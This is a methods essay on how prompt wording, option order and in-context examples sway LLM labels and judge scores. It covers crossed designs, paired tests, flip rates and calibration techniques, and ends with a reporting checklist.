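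Other studies suggest that such dispositions hold in fewer contexts than they appear to. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) changed the larger task the model was doing, for example from writing a news article to writing a video script. The model's broad rankings of outcomes mostly stayed the same, but its values on more subjective matters shifted by large factors. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values models expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those they expressed in long ones. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Claude mostly stayed neutral on general questions about its principles but took sides in concrete situations.

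Finally, some answers may reflect no stable judgement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whichever considerations come to mind. It distinguishes these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where the person has no preference at all, as with the respondents who gave opinions on laws they could not have heard of. Repeating a question doesn't distinguish the two, because answers vary in both cases.

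The best choice depends on the claim. Annotation needs a value for every text, so the average is the natural target, as long as the researcher also reports how many labels were stable. A decision about one person's comment needs the stricter standard. Claims about a model's values need evidence from its behaviour.

### Building the experiment

The researcher first lists the versions of the prompt that should all produce the same label. A useful test is whether a careful human coder with the same codebook would have any reason to change the label. Reordered options and faithful paraphrases pass this test, but competing definitions of a protest do not. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls the choice of versions substantive rather than technical, since it defines what is being averaged. Writing the list before seeing any labels keeps the researcher from dropping versions that give inconvenient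 results.

The next step is to cross the versions. With two orders, three wordings and two layouts, every comment goes through all 12 combinations, so each order appears equally often with each wording and layout. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compares a crossed design with a single-order design, each limited to 64 calls. The single-order design used 32 prompts in one order, and the crossed design used 16 prompts in both orders. Both made two calls for each prompt in each order. The crossed design detected an increase in Gemma's sensitivity to prompts 95.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the single-order design. The two did about equally well for Qwen, but only the crossed design could measure the effect of order.

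Ten options can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams Latin square, a set of ten orders in which every option appears once in each position and directly follows every other option once. Each model answered each case three times per order, giving 30 answers per case.

Rotating the list of options is simpler, but each option keeps the same neighbours. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation with eleven open models on two tasks with 20 options each. Reversing the list changed 33% of the answers when the models saw only one order. With averaging over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other.

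Everything except the framing has to stay fixed, as when Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with and without the user's line. A test of a judge should also reuse the same stored responses, because if the responses were new, a change in the verdicts could come from either the judge or the responses.

Repeating an identical prompt shows how much a model's scores vary by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored responses to 29 questions in 50 trials. Variation within the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in scores across both judges. Going by the study's reliability figures, the share was lower for each judge separately, at 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The combined figure is probably higher because it also includes differences between the judges.

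Running the same prompt repeatedly is no substitute for testing other versions of it. If a wording leads the model to label a sarcastic comment as hostile, it does so in every run, so the runs all repeat the same error. High agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

The design also needs a change that should have no effect, as a control. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured how strongly a source's framing and position affected Gemma 4's answers. The framing effect was 1.05 on the study's scale and the position effect was −0.27. A control for leftover effects of order was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.09. If the control had been 0.3, the method alone could have produced a position effect as large as the one measured.

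If the prompt contains solved examples, the researcher should draw several sets of them and use each set in every version of the prompt. Across the five sets that Ahmad and colleagues drew, accuracy with one example had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The average of five draws therefore has a standard error of about 3 points, and halving that error would take 20 draws.

### Analysing the pairs

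Because the same comments appear in both orders, the analysis can compare each comment with itself. Suppose the researcher runs each order once. About 30 comments change from "yes" to "no" when "yes" moves to second place, and about 6 change the other way. McNemar's test ignores the comments that stay the same and asks whether the changes favour one direction:

z = (30 − 6) / √(30 + 6) = 4

Chance alone would produce a result this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. A test that treated the two sets of labels as coming from different comments would give a z of only about 2.4.

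A researcher who tests several wordings can average the difference within each comment and then across comments. *AfriSyCo* (2026) did this for 1,415 cases and three families of prompts, in a test of how models respond when a user suggests a false answer. Its confidence intervals cover uncertainty about the cases but not about untested wordings.

McNemar's test misses changes that cancel out, while the flip rate catches them but also counts chance. In the example, 18% of labels differ between the two orders and 6% differ between two runs of the same order. The excess of 12 points has an exact meaning. If a comment gets "yes" with probability p in one order and q in the other, then

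flip rate between orders − average flip rate between repeats = (p − q)²

The excess averages 12% over the comments here because 24 of the 200 move all the way from "yes" to "no". If every comment's probability had instead moved by 12 points, the estimated share would have changed just as much, but the excess would have been only 1.4%. Comparing the excess with the change in the estimated share therefore shows whether an order effect is concentrated in a few comments or spread over all of them.

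The researcher can also split the variance in the labels by source. In the example, differences between comments account for 76%, chance for 12%, the interaction between comment and order for 11%, and order by itself for 1%. The interaction is large because the order changes the labels of some comments but not others.

Although small, the 1% corresponds to the shift from 62% to 50%. An effect that moves all comments equally does not change their ranking by hostility, but it matters to anyone reporting the share of comments that are hostile.

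Variance shares can also help decide how to divide a fixed number of calls between different wordings and repeated runs. If different wordings had an interaction of the same size, ten runs of one wording would leave an error variance of 11 + 12/10, or about 12% of the total. One run of each of ten wordings would leave 11/10 + 12/10, or about 2%.

### Why the balanced estimate may be wrong

The model answers "yes" 62% of the time when "yes" is listed first and 50% when it is listed second. The average, 56%, favours neither order, but it is the model's undistorted share only if the two orders shift the share by equal amounts in opposite directions. The data are also consistent with an undistorted share of 50%, where listing "yes" first adds 12 points and listing it second adds nothing.

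Balancing the order of the options also doesn't correct errors that a model makes in both orders, such as mistaking teasing for hostility wherever "yes" appears in the list. Zhang and colleagues tested their AnyJev models on a yes-or-no task, detecting attempts to hijack a model's instructions. Averaging over both orders cut the flip rate from 18% to zero, which is guaranteed with only two options, but average accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 73.3%. Of the seven models whose accuracy changed, only three improved.

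Labels that stay the same when the question is reframed can still be wrong. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then reordered the options or asked what the contribution was not. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed. In the rarest category, labels were sometimes more accurate for the papers whose label changed than for those whose label didn't. Measuring how far 56% is from the truth requires labels from outside the model, such as a human-coded sample.

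### Calibration

Counterbalancing the options cancels a preference for a position. It doesn't cancel a preference for the word "yes", or a push from examples that stay the same in every version. Calibration estimates such a preference and removes it from the label probabilities. (Statisticians also use the word for making a model's confidence match its accuracy, which is a separate aim.)

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed contextual calibration, which first replaces the item with a content-free input such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method then divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the content-free input, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

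Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a comment. Dividing the comment's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes from "yes" to "no". In log-odds of "yes", the method subtracts the 0.85 for "N/A" from the comment's 0.41. Under the additive model, this removes the effect of framing, as estimated from the answer to "N/A".

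*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that several calibration methods answer "yes" if the log-odds exceed a reference point. They differ in how they set that point. Contextual calibration assumes that an empty input should get equal probabilities and that the model has the same bias on that input as on real items.

Both assumptions can fail. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) examined a collection of tweets, about half of which were hateful. GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. An empty input would not reveal this preference, because it comes from the vocabulary of the collection.

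Their remedy, domain-context calibration, uses the model's average output on 20 jumbles of words from the collection as the reference. On three sets of tweets, GPT-3 without examples had an average macro-F1 of 51.5. Contextual calibration lowered it to 36.2, and domain-context calibration raised it to 61.4.

The vocabulary of a collection can also be real evidence about its labels. If someone gathered the tweets by searching for slurs and most of them are hateful, a high "hate" score for their jumbled words is partly correct. Using a score of 0.95 as the reference, the model would label a tweet "hate" only if it gave that label a probability above 95%, and it could miss many hateful tweets.

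The method in *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) averages each label's score over a batch of real, unlabelled items, with no artificial input, and subtracts that average from each item's score for that label. About ten items were enough for good results. The table shows accuracy for PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, with one example per label.

| Task | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
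|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 68.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |

Artificial inputs did worst on tasks that compare two texts. If both the question and the answer are "N/A", they match, so the input itself favors one label. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random words also create accidental connections.

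Batch calibration assumes that the labels are roughly balanced. If only 5% of comments are hostile, the average log-odds might be −3, and the method would move the decision threshold to −3. A comment with an 8% probability of being hostile would then get the label "hostile". AnyJev applies the correction at 0.75 of full strength, a value chosen with labelled data. According to its report, the correction lowers accuracy when the label frequencies are extreme.

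The method can also erase the difference a researcher is trying to measure. If one forum is more hostile than another and the researcher calibrates each one separately, both end up with an average of zero, and much of the difference disappears. To preserve it, the researcher needs to use a common reference for both forums.

A model's average answer mixes its bias with the true frequencies of the labels. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) compared average predictions with true frequencies for several zero-shot systems. The average prediction put 23% to 27% of the probability on the wrong labels for a hate-speech dataset, but at most about 3% for a set of requests sorted by purpose. Without human labels, a researcher cannot tell which case applies. Even a small labelled sample helps, because it lets the researcher choose how much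 of the estimated bias to subtract.

A fixed shift can't correct every error. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that this kind of calibration moves the border between two labels but doesn't change how items rank between them. It would therefore help the small models that answered "cat" after eight "cat" examples only if they still gave dogs a higher score for "dog" than they gave cats. The bias from the examples also changes whenever the examples do, so software that picks new examples for each comment would need a new reference each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to estimate that reference with less computation.

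### Long labels and separate questions

Labels of different lengths need a separate correction. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. For example, a label whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.081, below a one-token label with 0.3. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities raises the longer label's score to 0.43, above the one-token label's. This can overcorrect, because the later tokens of a label such as "Business & Finance" are easy to predict once the first has appeared.

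In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) take the geometric mean of the probabilities of a label's tokens and divide it by the same mean computed on empty inputs. Across eight datasets, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5. On two datasets with only four or five simple labels, all of which appeared in the in-context examples, scores fell by 4 to 6 points.

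Their prompts did not list the permitted labels, which probably made the models depend more on how natural each label sounded. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) did list them, and tested eleven newer and older open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The choice of scoring method seldom changed accuracy significantly. Replacing the labels with single letters avoids the length problem, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

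Another approach is to ask about each label separately. Li asked whether a paper's main contribution was a technical advance, then asked the same about a new finding and an interesting hypothesis, and rescaled the three probabilities of "yes" to add up to 1. Each question names only one label, so the order of the labels can't affect the answer. The method assumes that any tendency to say "yes" is equally strong for every label. It also stops the model from comparing the labels, which may reduce accuracy when a codebook defines them by contrast.

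Rescaling also discards information. If all three labels have a probability of 0.9, they all seem to fit, and if all three have 0.1, none seems to. Rescaling turns both cases into one third each. Li measures reliability by how far the rescaled probabilities are from an even split. This score identifies papers on which the model is undecided, but it is also high when the model is confidently wrong.

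### Choosing a method

An evaluator with access to token probabilities should first check how much of the probability falls on the permitted labels. In Zhang and colleagues' work on AnyJev, a fault in the prompt template for one open model left the labels with a 0.000 share of the probability, but the answers read off still looked plausible. Near-certain probabilities are another warning sign, and Kang recommends checking for them before interpreting any pattern. If both checks pass, averaging log-odds over the orders works better than averaging probabilities, because it exactly cancels an additive position bias.

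Token probabilities also identify doubtful labels better than stated confidence or repeated sampling. Cook and Song measured how often a correct label had higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Methods based on token probabilities reached 74% to 77%, while the other two approaches reached 57% to 66%.

Without token probabilities, researchers can separate framing from judgement mainly by counterbalancing prompts and repeating runs. Contextual calibration is then hard to apply because it divides by the estimated probability of each answer to a content-free input such as "N/A". If a model answers "yes" to "N/A" in all 20 runs, the estimate for "no" is zero and the division is undefined.

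When the items have correct answers, a researcher can use a labelled sample to find which prompt or correction works best, as long as they report accuracy on other items. Answers about opinions and values cannot be scored for accuracy, but they can be checked for coherence. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents pairs of moral principles in both orders and checks whether the model's choices are transitive. A model that ranks loyalty above fairness and fairness above purity, for example, should also rank loyalty above purity. Frequent failures would suggest that the choices do not follow a single ranking.

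*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends first testing whether a judge is consistent across prompts, and comparing it with people only if it passes. The comparison is still necessary because a judge can be consistently lenient.

Batch calibration is a poor choice for simulated respondents because it would pull lopsided public opinion toward an even split. Human answers also depend on the form of the question, so it is better to report results for each form separately, as survey researchers do with split ballots, than to search for one corrected figure.

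### What to report

- The model version, its settings, and the full prompt, including the codebook, context files and output format.
- The method for reading off labels, and the share of unusable answers or of probability outside the permitted labels.
- The versions that the researcher treated as equivalent, and whether that choice came before the results.
- The label rate for every version as well as the average.
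- The flip rate between versions next to the flip rate between identical prompts, and the result of the harmless control.
- The number of example sets and the spread of results across them.
- Any calibration, with its reference input, its strength, the labelled data behind it, and the uncalibrated results.
- Agreement with human labels, separately for each group that the study compares.
- The share of items with a stable label, and whether the main finding holds in every version.
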